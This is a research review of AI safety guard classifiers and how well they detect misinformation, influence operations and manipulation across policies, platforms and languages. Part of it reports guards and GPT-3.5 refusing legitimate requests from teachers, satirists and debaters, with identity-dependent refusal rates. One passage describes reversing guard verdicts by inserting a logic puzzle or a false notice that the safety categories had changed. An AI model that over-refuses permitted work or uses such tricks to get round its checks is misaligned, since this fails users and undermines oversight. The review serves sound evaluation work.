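Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, instead started from published rules. Their dataset is unrelated to the PolyGuard guard model. A software agent collected more than 150 policies from websites, companies, regulators and professional bodies. GPT-4o then extracted over 1,000 specific rules from them and grouped these into more than 400 categories.

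Language models with little or no safety training then wrote examples that broke each rule. A model also made a harmless version of each example, changing as little as possible, for instance by giving the text an educational or satirical purpose. The dataset contains more than 100,000 examples, split roughly equally between violating and harmless ones. Its social media section draws on the rules of six platforms and consists of posts, some followed by an instruction to a chatbot, such as "Enhance the tone in the post."

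The team ran 19 guards with their default settings. Qwen3Guard and Nemotron 3.5 were not among them. The table shows F1 scores for eight of the 19 in the categories closest to misinformation and influence operations. MD-Judge 2 is a later version of SALAD-Bench's classifier.

| Guard | Health misinformation (YouTube) | Elections (YouTube) | Elections (Spotify) | Misinformation (Instagram) | Coordinated interference (Instagram) | Identity misrepresentation (Instagram) |
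|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructed as a guard | 0.886 | 0.836 | 0.637 | 0.832 | 0.741 | 0.473 |
| MD-Judge 2 | 0.872 | 0.818 | 0.636 | 0.765 | 0.736 | 0.429 |
| WildGuard | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.721 | 0.774 | 0.759 | 0.547 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.762 | 0.722 | 0.504 | 0.692 | 0.452 | 0.442 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.755 | 0.750 | 0.524 | 0.673 | 0.372 | 0.370 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.507 | 0.236 | 0.121 | 0.220 | 0.080 | 0.000 |
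| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 0.221 | 0.370 | 0.287 | 0.179 | 0.190 | 0.150 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.053 | 0.130 | 0.073 | 0.160 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| Flagging everything | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The last row is a calculation, not one of the team's results. When half of the examples are violations, a program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.667. Llama Guard 4's F1 for misinformation on Instagram is only slightly higher, at 0.692.

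The guards scored worst on violations that their taxonomies don't cover. OpenAI's, Amazon's and Google's tools have no misinformation category and missed most of these violations, though they may have been applying their own policies correctly. Llama Guard's score on Instagram's misinformation category rose from 0.045 for the first version to 0.692 for the fourth. On YouTube's election rules, its score rose from 0.383 for Llama Guard 2 to 0.750 for Llama Guard 3, whose model card includes an "Elections" category.

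The guards were worse at detecting false identities than false claims. Their average F1 on Instagram, across all 19 guards, was 0.64 for harassment of protected groups, 0.41 for misinformation, 0.36 for coordinated interference and 0.24 for identity misrepresentation. Even the best score for identity misrepresentation, 0.596 for the smaller Granite Guardian, was lower than the score a program would get by flagging everything. The invented voters in (e) involve this kind of deception.

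F1 does not show which kind of error a guard makes. On Instagram's misinformation category, Kang and colleagues measured both:

| Guard | Violations flagged | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 90.2% | 42.8% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 74.5% | 20.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 69.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 54.9% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o balanced missed violations and false flags better. It caught 81.0% of the violations and, judging by its F1, flagged about 14% of the harmless examples. WildGuard did worst on health claims on Spotify, where it caught 99.7% of the violations but, judging by its F1 of 0.759, also flagged about 63% of the harmless examples.

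Ordinary harmless prompts would produce far fewer false positives, because most have nothing to do with vaccines or elections. These rates better indicate how often the classifiers wrongly flag people who discuss false claims for legitimate reasons.

A classifier's scores on the same topic can also differ widely between platforms. GPT-4o scored 0.836 on YouTube's election rules and 0.637 on Spotify's. YouTube's category contains nine rules and Spotify's only three, so one unusual rule could have a large effect on the Spotify score. Anyone claiming that a guard "detects election misinformation" would need to specify which rules it was tested on.

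### Why the evidence on misinformation and manipulation is thin

Poly-Guard is the most detailed source of results by category, but the accuracy of each label depends on whether a language model followed its instructions. If the model made only small changes to a false post, the "harmless" version may still be misleading, and a guard would be right to flag it. The violating examples may also be easier to recognise than real ones, because the instructions asked for "clear and actionable" violations.

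Many of the examples are also finished posts, whereas an input guard mostly reads requests.

There is even less evidence on manipulation. Part of Poly-Guard covers the EU's AI Act, and its 27 categories include deception and subliminal manipulation as well as subjects such as biometric identification. The smaller Granite Guardian had the best F1 across all 27, at 0.679. WildGuard scored 0.566, and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.053 because it caught only 3.8% of the violations. These scores average manipulation with unrelated subjects, so they show little about how well any guard detects manipulation.

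Kang and colleagues also measured how easily an attacker can reverse a correct verdict. They selected violations that five guards had all flagged, then added text designed to mislead the guards, such as a logic puzzle or a false notice that the safety categories had changed. On average, WildGuard let through 19.8% of the altered examples, GPT-4o 64.5% and the larger Granite Guardian 92.8%. WildGuard's rate was near zero for the practices that the AI Act prohibits outright, which include deception and subliminal manipulation. This suggests that such text rarely changes WildGuard's correct verdicts on manipulation, but the test excluded any manipulation that WildGuard had originally missed.

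None of these categories covers honest persuasion, so they don't show how often a guard would flag fundraising emails like the one in (d), the most likely kind of false positive for an operator who permits campaigning.

### Political prompts in Chinese

The Qwen team separately tested guards on its own set of 1,412 Chinese prompts about politically sensitive subjects, 862 of them labeled "harmful". According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard scored 0.886 in strict mode and 0.723 in loose mode, while the other developers' guards scored between 0.057 and 0.483.

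A program that flagged all 1,412 prompts would score 0.758, higher than every guard here except Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The difference between Qwen3Guard's two modes shows that it labelled many of the harmful prompts only "controversial".

Language explains only part of the other guards' poor results. PolyGuard scored 0.872 on a Chinese translation of WildGuard's test set, so it can handle Chinese, but it scored only 0.483 on the political prompts. More likely, its policy treats many of these prompts as acceptable. Qwen3Guard had an advantage because Alibaba wrote its policy, trained it and labelled the test. Its score shows that it reproduces Alibaba's view of which political prompts are harmful, but the test does not separate false claims from merely sensitive subjects.

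The Qwen team also tested whether a smaller version of its guard assigned unsafe content to the right category, and reports strong results for every category except copyright. The test contained only unsafe items, so it could not measure how often the guard mistakes a harmless political discussion for a violation.

In *TWGuard*, a study from Taiwan, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested several guards on 665 prompts, mostly from a chatbot for Taiwanese users and a popular discussion forum. About 532 of the prompts were harmless. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of these, or 3.9%, and 18 of the 21 concerned politics. The researchers' own guard, a version of Llama Guard 3 trained on Taiwanese data, wrongly flagged one harmless prompt.

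One of Qwen3Guard's false positives was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Tsai Ing-wen as Taiwan's president. The statement was to cover the war's implications for Taiwan and suggest a diplomatic strategy. The annotators considered this ordinary civic discussion. Under Alibaba's policy, an invented statement by a real president could arguably count as false information about a public figure, particularly if the user published it as genuine. But nothing in the request suggests that the user planned to do so, and writing a speech for a politician is a common classroom exercise.

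Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them political. This does not by itself prove a bias against political prompts, because many of the 532 harmless prompts may have been political. If half were, Qwen3Guard flagged 6.8% of the harmless political prompts and 1.1% of the others. The rates would be equal only if about six in seven of the harmless prompts were political. That seems unlikely, but the study does not report the share.

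The comparison also favoured the Taiwanese guard, because its training data and the test came from the same collection and followed the same labelling rules. Still, the extra training does not seem to have made it worse on other tests. On ToxicChat it reached an F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.538 for Llama Guard 3.

An operator could reduce these false positives by using Qwen3Guard's loose mode, which had about a third of strict mode's false-positive rate in the Taiwanese test. But the Qwen team's political test suggests that loose mode would also miss many prompts that Alibaba considers harmful. Operators whose policies differ from Alibaba's might not want those prompts flagged.

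### Teachers, fact-checkers and satirists

People who work with false claims have to write prompts that contain them. A fact-checker might paste in a rumour and ask where it came from, and a teacher might ask for a misleading article, as in (c). Poly-Guard's harmless examples come closest to testing classifiers on such prompts, because the instructions for writing them suggested purposes such as awareness, education and satire.

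WildGuard flagged 42.8% of these examples in Instagram's misinformation category, so a teacher or satirist using it could expect frequent refusals. The flags may result from its policy rather than from misinterpreting the text, since WildGuard's annotation rules would probably count (c) as harmful.

Llama Guard 3 flagged only 8.2% of the same harmless examples, but it missed 45% of the violations. Someone choosing between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard would have to either inconvenience teachers or let more false posts through. The tradeoff can be milder, since GPT-4o caught far more violations than Llama Guard 3 and flagged only about a third as many harmless examples as WildGuard.

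The Poly-Guard results combine all these purposes, so they cannot show whether fact-checkers are wrongly flagged less often than satirists. Fact-checkers probably are when they ask a question about a claim, because the question clearly signals that they want to examine it. Satire and fiction are harder to classify, because the instruction may be the only thing that distinguishes them from ordinary falsehoods.

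### Users' politics and identity

A classifier could also treat the same request differently depending on who seems to be asking. An early study of this possibility examined a chatbot's refusals rather than a separate classifier. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short introduction from an invented user. Some introductions revealed the user's politics, age, ethnicity or gender, and others revealed only a favourite American football team.

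The political requests asked for arguments or proposals on divisive issues. GPT-3.5 refused more often when the request did not fit the user's apparent politics:

| Request | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| For a right-leaning position | 44% refused | 76% refused |
| For a left-leaning position | 68% refused | 40% refused |

GPT-3.5 therefore refused people more often when they asked for the other side's views. A liberal student preparing to debate a conservative would have been refused more often than a conservative who asked for the same arguments. Averaged over both kinds of user, the model refused 60% of right-leaning requests and 54% of left-leaning ones, but the two groups of requests were not matched, so this difference is weak evidence of a political slant.

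Less direct information about users also affected refusals. The more conservative a football team's supporters were, the more closely refusals to its fans resembled refusals to openly conservative users, with a correlation of 0.42. The model refused Asian-American users more often than users from other ethnic groups, and it refused women more often than men when they asked for information it was supposed to withhold.

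The experiment exaggerates how often such differences would arise in practice, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and answered for others. ChatGPT wrote the introductions, five for each identity, and some were caricatures. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

The design would work just as well on a guard model. A developer could compare the guard's scores for the same political request after different introductions, or for requests to write the same email for candidates from different parties. If a guard judged each prompt separately, the user's identity could not affect the score unless the prompt revealed it. The risk would be greater with a guard that reads the whole conversation, since the user may have said who they were earlier.

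### Less widely used languages

A guard that works well in English can fail in other languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes results on RTP-LX, a set of toxic and harmless prompts in about 40 languages:

| Guard | English | Arabic | Indonesian | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.939 | 0.173 | 0.415 | 0.375 |
| PolyGuard | 0.912 | 0.849 | 0.746 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 0.921 | 0.884 | 0.753 | 0.839 |
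| Qwen3Guard, loose | 0.748 | 0.435 | 0.549 | 0.439 |

WildGuard performed best of these guards in English but worst in Arabic. Multilingual training prevented most of this drop in performance for PolyGuard and for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Qwen3Guard's loose mode did much worse outside English, so an operator who chose it to protect political discussion in English could unknowingly weaken protection against abuse in Arabic.

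The scores of more recent guards vary less between languages. Singh and colleagues report that on LinguaSafe, a multilingual test, Qwen3Guard scored 0.759 in English and 0.742 in Thai, while Nemotron 3.5 scored 0.713 and 0.710. Granite Guardian 3.3 matched Nemotron in English but fell to 0.526 in Thai.

Nemotron 3.5 and Qwen3Guard averaged 0.854 and 0.853 on prompts from seven multilingual test collections. The near-tie depends heavily on one collection, a version of NVIDIA's Aegis data adapted to different cultures, on which Nemotron scored 0.97 and Qwen3Guard 0.86. Without it, the averages would be about 0.84 and 0.85. Nemotron's training data included multilingual safety data from NVIDIA, which may have helped it on that collection.

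Developers build many multilingual tests by translating English prompts. A translated prompt about American elections does not show whether a guard would detect a rumour spreading in Jakarta. The same word can also mean different things in two places that share a language. Chu and colleagues cite a Mandarin term that commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" elsewhere.

An error analysis of Llama Guard 3 suggests that unfamiliar usage can cause a classifier to miss harmful prompts more often than it flags harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of about 133 unsafe Taiwanese prompts (43.6%) but flagged only 14 harmless ones (2.6%). Roughly 69% of the prompts it missed used a question format from Taiwanese internet slang, in which the writer poses an insult or a harmful suggestion as a request for information. In one, the writer asked how many years it would take for homosexuals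 to become extinct, now that they could marry.

This format is a particular problem for misinformation, because "Which vaccine causes autism?" may be sincere on one forum and sarcastic on another. If developers train a classifier to flag such questions from a forum known for sarcasm, it may also flag people elsewhere who want an answer.

Singh and colleagues warn that their guard could block too much from some communities and miss harm in dialects and languages that its training data barely covers. They advise operators to test it on their own users' messages. A test for misinformation would need to include local rumours and ordinary political conversation in each language, labelled by people who know how the language is used there.

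## Do finer labels, stated intent or written policies help?

Some prompts, such as a teacher's request for a false article to use in class, are hard to label as either "safe" or "unsafe". Developers have tried to classify them better by adding a middle label, training the classifier to describe what the user wants before it judges, and giving it the operator's written policy along with each prompt. Some of these changes have raised scores for harmful prompts in general, but none of the studies below reports a separate score for requests for misinformation or persuasion.

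### How Qwen3Guard learned the label "controversial"

Qwen3Guard's third label is for content "whose harmfulness may be context-dependent or subject to disagreement" between applications. Very few training examples had this label at first. The team created more by training models that would disagree, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

The team split the training data in half and trained two models on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Both models then labelled the second half, and the team marked every item whose two labels differed as "controversial". It then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Because each model labelled only data it had not been trained on, it could not repeat memorised labels.

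This works because the label a model gives a doubtful prompt depends partly on how common each label was in training. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples gives a prompt a 0.60 probability of being unsafe, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Doubling the safe examples would halve the odds, lowering the probability to 0.43, and the model would pass the prompt. Doubling the unsafe examples instead would double the odds, raising the probability to 0.75, and the model would flag it. With these invented ratios, the two models would give different labels to every prompt that the balanced model scored between 0.33 and 0.67. Real models follow this arithmetic only roughly.

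The report contradicts itself about which model is stricter. It first describes an experiment in which doubling the safe examples made a model more permissive, as in the calculation above. It later calls the model trained with extra safe examples "Strict" and states that this model tends to answer "unsafe". The later passage is probably wrong. The error doesn't affect the labels, because an item is labelled controversial whenever the models disagree. But a developer who followed the later passage to build a strict guard could end up with a lenient one.

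The method finds prompts near a model's decision boundary, which are not always the prompts that operators disagree about. A prompt can be near the boundary because similar training examples were mislabeled, or far from it even though operators have opposite policies on it. For example, Perplexity forbids political campaigning, but if nearly all the campaign emails in the training data were labeled "safe", both models would pass the fundraising email in (d), and it would never become controversial.

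Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", lets an operator choose between a strict mode and a loose one, and the better choice varied from test to test. Qwen3Guard also names a category, so an operator could, for example, pass controversial prompts about politics and block controversial prompts about weapons.

### Grading severity within a category

A policy can also grade the severity of the content itself. Alloula and colleagues used such a policy, similar to one from the AI company Cohere, in their study of language models as safety judges. The policy's misinformation category covers false but widely believed theories, such as conspiracy theories, and misinformation about politics and civic processes. Neutral information about such a theory is low severity, and anything that promotes it, openly or by implication, is high severity. Under the policy, only high-severity content counts as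 unsafe.

This rule handles (a) well, because a question about vaccines and autism belongs to the category but promotes nothing. The news article in (b) is clearly high severity. The rule is less helpful for (c), where the article would promote the false claim but the user wants a class to criticise it. Annotators would still need to know whether to grade the article or the request. The policy has no category for persuasion, so it doesn't cover (d), and it would cover the ten posts in (e) only if annotators counted the invented authors as misleading information.

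Grading severity also makes labels easier to reuse. Professional annotators recorded the category and the severity separately for 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. To relabel the prompts for a stricter policy, the researchers only had to count low-severity content as unsafe. With a single "safe" or "unsafe" label per prompt, they would have had to hire people to read every prompt again.

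It is less clear that the grades help a model judge prompts. The 13 models in the study averaged 67.2% balanced accuracy on the multilingual prompts when they received this policy. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts, so guessing scores 50%.) These prompts were hard because the safe ones closely resembled unsafe ones and about half required local knowledge. Leaving the policy out changed accuracy by only about two percentage points, apparently because the models had already learned a similar idea of safety.

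### Training a guard to state what the user wants

*Paved with True Intents* introduces AIMS, a dataset that pairs 1,275 hard prompts from WildGuardMix with human descriptions of what the user wants. To find these prompts, the researchers trained three copies of an encoder on a tenth of the English training data and had them score the rest. They kept prompts with an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these were disguised.

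Six university students divided the prompts among themselves and did not see the original labels. For each prompt, they wrote one sentence about the user's goal, such as "Get ways to insult someone", and chose one of four labels from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The researchers later reduced these to "safe" and "harmful". Students could also mark a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical or too ambiguous. The researchers discarded 11.4% of the annotations, mostly for this reason, so some of the most ambiguous prompts are probably missing.

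For the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, the kappa for safe versus harmful was 0.55. WildGuard's annotators had reached the same figure, by a slightly different formula, on a test set that was not limited to hard prompts, so the students may have agreed unusually well. But nobody labelled the same prompts without describing the user's goal, so the study cannot show that writing the descriptions helped. The students' labels matched the original WildGuardMix labels for about 72% of prompts. They marked 15.2% of all the prompts as harmful where the original label was "safe", and 12.3% as safe where it was "harmful".

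The researchers used AIMS to train guards in four ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the guard learned to write the human description and then the label.
- **Preference learning:** the fine-tuned guard learned to prefer the human description and label to wrong interpretations that it had written itself.
- **Distillation:** a large model received the correct label and the human description and wrote a short justification, and a smaller model learned to reproduce all three.
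- **Reinforcement learning:** the guard wrote its own reasoning, description and label. It earned a reward only if the label was correct, and a larger one if another model judged the description faithful to the human one.

The table shows F1 scores on five sets of test prompts. The first three rows are comparison models that had no training on AIMS.

| Model | WildGuard's test set | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | Average |
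|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.738 | 0.836 | 0.705 | 0.441 | 0.736 | 0.691 |
| WildGuard | 0.888 | 0.945 | 0.809 | 0.652 | 0.724 | 0.804 |
| GPT-5.4, a general model | 0.880 | 0.920 | 0.809 | 0.676 | 0.791 | 0.815 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.856 | 0.908 | 0.803 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.792 |
| Preference learning | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.824 | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.812 |
| Distillation | 0.876 | 0.936 | 0.805 | 0.702 | 0.792 | 0.822 |
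| Reinforcement learning, reward for label only | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.833 | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for label and description | 0.863 | 0.958 | 0.808 | 0.743 | 0.809 | 0.836 |

The guard in the last row has only eight billion parameters and was trained on very few prompts, yet it had the best average of any model in the study. Rewarding faithful descriptions raised its average from 0.818 to 0.836, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.807 to 0.830 and 0.824 to 0.847).

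Better labels account for about half of the gain in a controlled version of the distillation experiment. The average was 0.800 with the original WildGuardMix labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 with the students' labels and descriptions.

The gain from preference learning is doubtful. The researchers ran that training ten times and reported the run that did best on separate validation data. The ten runs averaged 0.795, barely above the 0.792 from fine-tuning alone. The validation data came from ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0, which also supplied two of the five test sets, so the choice of final models may have slightly favoured those two tests.

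A guard can also describe a prompt's goal incorrectly. On WildGuard's test set, 69% of the fine-tuned guard's errors were harmful prompts that it labelled safe, often after repeating the prompt's cover story in its description. Preference learning and reinforcement learning corrected many of its errors, but about 30% remained whichever method the researchers used. Disguised prompts and requests with both harmful and harmless uses were common among these errors.

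### Can one message reveal intent?

The AIMS guidelines define intent narrowly, as the output that the user wants. Annotators had to identify it from the prompt alone, without guessing at motives that the text did not support or describing any jailbreak tactic. Under these rules (b) is easy to annotate, because the user wants a news article saying that vaccines cause autism. But that description repeats the request without adding the user's motives.

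For (c), an annotator would have to decide whether the media-literacy class is part of the goal or a cover story to leave out. An example from AIMS suggests that some annotators would leave it out. A user who claimed to be studying how people perceive humour asked for a comedy sketch about refugees. The annotator wrote "Get a script for a comedy sketch about refugees", without mentioning the study, and chose "uncertain harmful". If annotators treated (c) the same way, its description would be identical to the one for (b), and a guard trained on such descriptions would learn to ignore the teacher's explanation.

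Ignoring a stated purpose makes sense for bomb recipes, which are dangerous whoever asks for them. It makes less sense for misinformation, which does much less harm to readers who know it is false. But the user in (c) may have invented the class, and training can't teach a guard to tell an honest version of that request from a dishonest one.

Describing the user's goal should help more when the wording contains some evidence of that goal. Suppose the user in (e) added "so nobody can tell they come from our campaign". A guard that had to write down the goal before choosing a label would probably mention the deception, whereas one that chose a label immediately might base it only on the request for ten polite posts about local politics.

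### Giving the guard a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier is never given the policy behind its labels and has to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples. When the rules change, the developer has to retrain it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, instead receive a policy along with the content and reason about how the policy applies to the content.

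OpenAI recommends this approach for harms that change quickly, nuanced subjects, and developers with too few examples to train a classifier. Misinformation fits all three descriptions. If a new rumour about a polling place appeared, an operator could add a rule against it the same day, before anyone had collected training examples.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once. A result counted as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of inputs and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the same models before the special training. These figures may look worse than they are. If each input came with ten policies and errors were independent, a model would need to be right about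 each policy 92.6% of the time to reach 46.3% overall. (Ten is an invented number.)

OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than these models, and that the models are slow and expensive to run on every message. Their written reasoning can misstate the policy, so operators should not rely on it as an account of the rules.

*SingGuard* describes a way to train a guard to follow changing rules. The developers worried that guards learn to link certain content with a fixed label and then fail to apply a new policy. So they trained SingGuard on the same content under different policies, working out the correct label for each. A new exemption or a broader rule could change an example's label from unsafe to safe or the reverse. For misinformation, a developer could include (c) in the training data twice, once with a rule against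 all false news articles and once with the same rule plus an exemption for teaching.

SingGuard's slow mode checks the rules one by one before answering. On examples with changed rules, this mode was more accurate on average than Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model (0.7415 compared with 0.6465), but it was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

Some guards cannot use a new policy at all. *AdaGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard with user-defined rules, included Qwen3Guard in its comparison and put the policy in its input, but reports that Qwen3Guard kept to its fixed taxonomy.

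### Reasoning does not always improve the verdict

Singh and colleagues found that reasoning first did not change Nemotron 3.5's average F1 on custom policies, although in theory it should help a guard apply an unfamiliar policy. Reasoning raised F1 on five of the nine policies and scenarios, lowered it on three and made no difference on one.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested a general model, Qwen3.6, with four sets of instructions. Adding reasoning made the model write more text with every set but did not improve its detection of misuse with any of them.

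The SingGuard developers suggest one reason. Their guard gives a quick verdict before it reasons, and ordinary training could lead it to defend that verdict instead of checking the rules. They therefore excluded the first word of the output from reinforcement learning updates, so that the guard learned from its reasoning and final answer. This explanation may not apply to Nemotron 3.5, which writes its reasoning before any verdict.

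### Do models apply the policy or their own idea of safety?

Alloula and colleagues rewrote their policy in two ways to test whether models would follow the changes. One version classed every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sex as unsafe. The other classed even neutral information about a harmful subject as unsafe, so a question like (a) would become a violation. On the multilingual prompts, the models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on average, but they changed only about 5%.

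Most of the models could follow unfamiliar rules when the subject was harmless. Under an absurd policy that made only ball sports unsafe, they classified over 95% of sports examples correctly. Llama Guard 4 and an older Nemotron guard did significantly worse, perhaps because their training had tied the word "unsafe" closely to particular harms. Alloula and colleagues do not mention this problem for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the only guard in their study that OpenAI had trained to read policies.

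Avoiding the word "unsafe" helped. When the researchers asked the models to sort the prompts into "category 1" and "category 2", with the same definitions, the models changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new policy. Their accuracy did not always improve as much:

| Policy and material | "Safe" or "unsafe" | "Category 1" or "category 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm safe, sex unsafe; prompts only | 57.5% | 68.1% |
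| Neutral information unsafe; prompts only | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Neutral information unsafe; prompts with responses | 68.4% | 49.4% |

The last row suggests that some of the extra changes were mistakes. An operator could still try neutral category names with a general model, but should test them on labelled prompts first.

Language models reacted much more strongly to a changed policy in another study, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), where they judged whether AI agents' actions followed a written policy. Switching from a strict version to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction. But rewording the policy without changing its meaning had effects of similar size, so an operator who edits a rule cannot assume that every changed verdict results from the new meaning.

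These results may be compatible. Alloula and colleagues reversed the status of whole subjects, such as sexual content, on which developers train models heavily. Models may more readily follow a rule that is only made stricter or more lenient overall. They might also easily apply a rule that permitted campaign emails like (d), because their default judgments about campaign emails are probably weaker than those about self-harm, but none of these studies tested this.

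Detailed rules seem to help general models more than guard models. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Adding specific rules and exceptions to a list of labels roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. On a random sample of posts, Llama Guard reached an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from, and the full policy did not close the gap. People judged only 2.7% of the 1,000 posts in that sample unsafe, so these scores depend on about 27 violations.

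### Response bias and discriminability

Flagging fewer posts can raise F1 even if a model is no better at distinguishing violations from harmless posts. Signal detection theory, which comes from psychology, separates these two effects. Discriminability (d′) measures how well a classifier tells violations from harmless prompts. Response bias, measured by the criterion (c), describes how readily it flags anything:

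d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is recall and FA is the false-positive rate. The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A lower c means the classifier flags prompts more readily.

Suppose that an operator tries different instructions on 100 violating and 100 harmless prompts. The counts are invented.

| Result of the instructions | Violating prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | d′ | c |
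|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0 |
| More cautious | 93 | 31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| More lenient | 69 | 7 | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| More discriminating | 93 | 7 | 2.95 | 0 |

With the cautious instructions, the classifier catches nine more violations but also flags 15 more harmless prompts, and d′ stays almost the same. Only the instructions in the last row make the classifier better at telling violations from harmless prompts.

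Now suppose that only 100 of 10,000 prompts are violations. With the same error rates, the lenient instructions would raise F1 from 0.10 to 0.16, because they would prevent almost 900 false positives. Some of the improvement that Majumdar and colleagues measured on their random sample could have arisen this way, since violations were rare there too.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied this method to 13 chatbots. The researchers wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a default for uncertain cases. The researchers counted how often the chatbots refused safe and unsafe requests.

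The kind of system prompt affected response bias (c) much more than discriminability (d′). The average c was 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusal and 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts for all 13 models. The kind of prompt accounted for 28.6% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8.0% of the corresponding variation in d′.

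More explicit prompts also made the chatbots more cautious without making them reliably better at telling requests apart. Average c fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit prompts and 0.363 for prompts with a default. Average d′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, and the differences were not statistically significant. Part of the fall in c is unsurprising, because a default could be an instruction to refuse when unsure. d′ depended far more on the choice of model than on the system prompt.

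These findings may not transfer fully to guards, because Gupta and Tanwisuth measured refusals by chatbots, and a chatbot can recognise a harmful request without refusing it. Their system prompts also described general priorities and did not define categories of harm. A policy that gives a model new information could still improve discriminability, as notes about unfamiliar slang did in the study by Alloula and colleagues.

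The little evidence on guards themselves is similar. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* replaced Llama Guard 4's own taxonomy with the benchmark's policy list. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.913 to 0.928 on one part of the benchmark and was almost unchanged on another (0.803 to 0.802). This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so it does not depend on a threshold.

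An operator who only wants a guard to flag more or fewer prompts can move its threshold instead of writing a new policy, if the guard supplies a score. The effect is the same and easier to control. Switching between Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes also mainly changes response bias. A written policy is worth the effort when the operator wants to change the verdicts on particular prompts, such as passing (d) while still flagging (e).

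### Tests on misinformation and persuasion

Several of these studies included misinformation but did not score it separately:

| Change | Closest test | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| "Controversial" label | Qwen3Guard on Chinese political prompts | Combines false claims with other sensitive subjects |
| Severity grades | Prompts from Alloula and colleagues, with misinformation as one of five categories | One score for all five |
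| Stated intent | AIMS, whose annotators received WildGuard's misinformation definitions | One score for all harms |
| Written policy | Nemotron 3.5 on nine policies and scenarios | No policy specifically on misinformation |

In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI tested the model as a chatbot and scored whether it gave unsafe answers to a group of jailbreak prompts about abuse, disinformation and hate. That score doesn't measure how well the model classifies such prompts. The Bluesky posts had labels for subjects such as sexual content, threats and rudeness, but none for misinformation.

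There is even less evidence on persuasion. In the closest experiment, by Akbulut and colleagues, a language model applied written definitions of manipulative cues to Gemini's responses rather than to users' requests. It did much better on clear examples than on borderline ones.

A developer could test whether a guard follows a written policy by changing the policy and rerunning prompts like the five examples. Under a rule against all false medical articles, both (b) and (c) should be violations, and adding an exemption for teaching should allow only (c). Replacing a ban on campaign material with a ban on deceptive campaigns should allow (d) but not (e), provided that the new rule names fake personas. If the guard also started to pass (b) or (e), it would have become more lenient without applying the distinction in the rule.

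## What are the verdicts good for in live use?

When a classifier flags a prompt, the developer can block it, warn the user, have the main model answer carefully, send the conversation to a reviewer, or add the flag to the account's record. The choice matters because requests for election misinformation and influence operations are so rare that most flags would be wrong, even with a good classifier.

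### Possible responses to a flag

| Response | Effect on someone wrongly flagged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Gets no answer | The news article in (b) |
| Warn | Sees an unnecessary notice | A question about where to vote |
| Answer with care | Gets an answer with a correction or label they may not need | The article for a class in (c) |
| Send to review | A stranger may read the conversation | The ten posts in (e) |
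| Add to the account's record | None, unless more flags follow | A request for just one of those posts |

A wrong flag does the most damage when it blocks a request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) mentions an earlier defence against jailbreaks that refused 0.38% of live traffic. That refusal rate and the extra computing the system needed made it hard to deploy.

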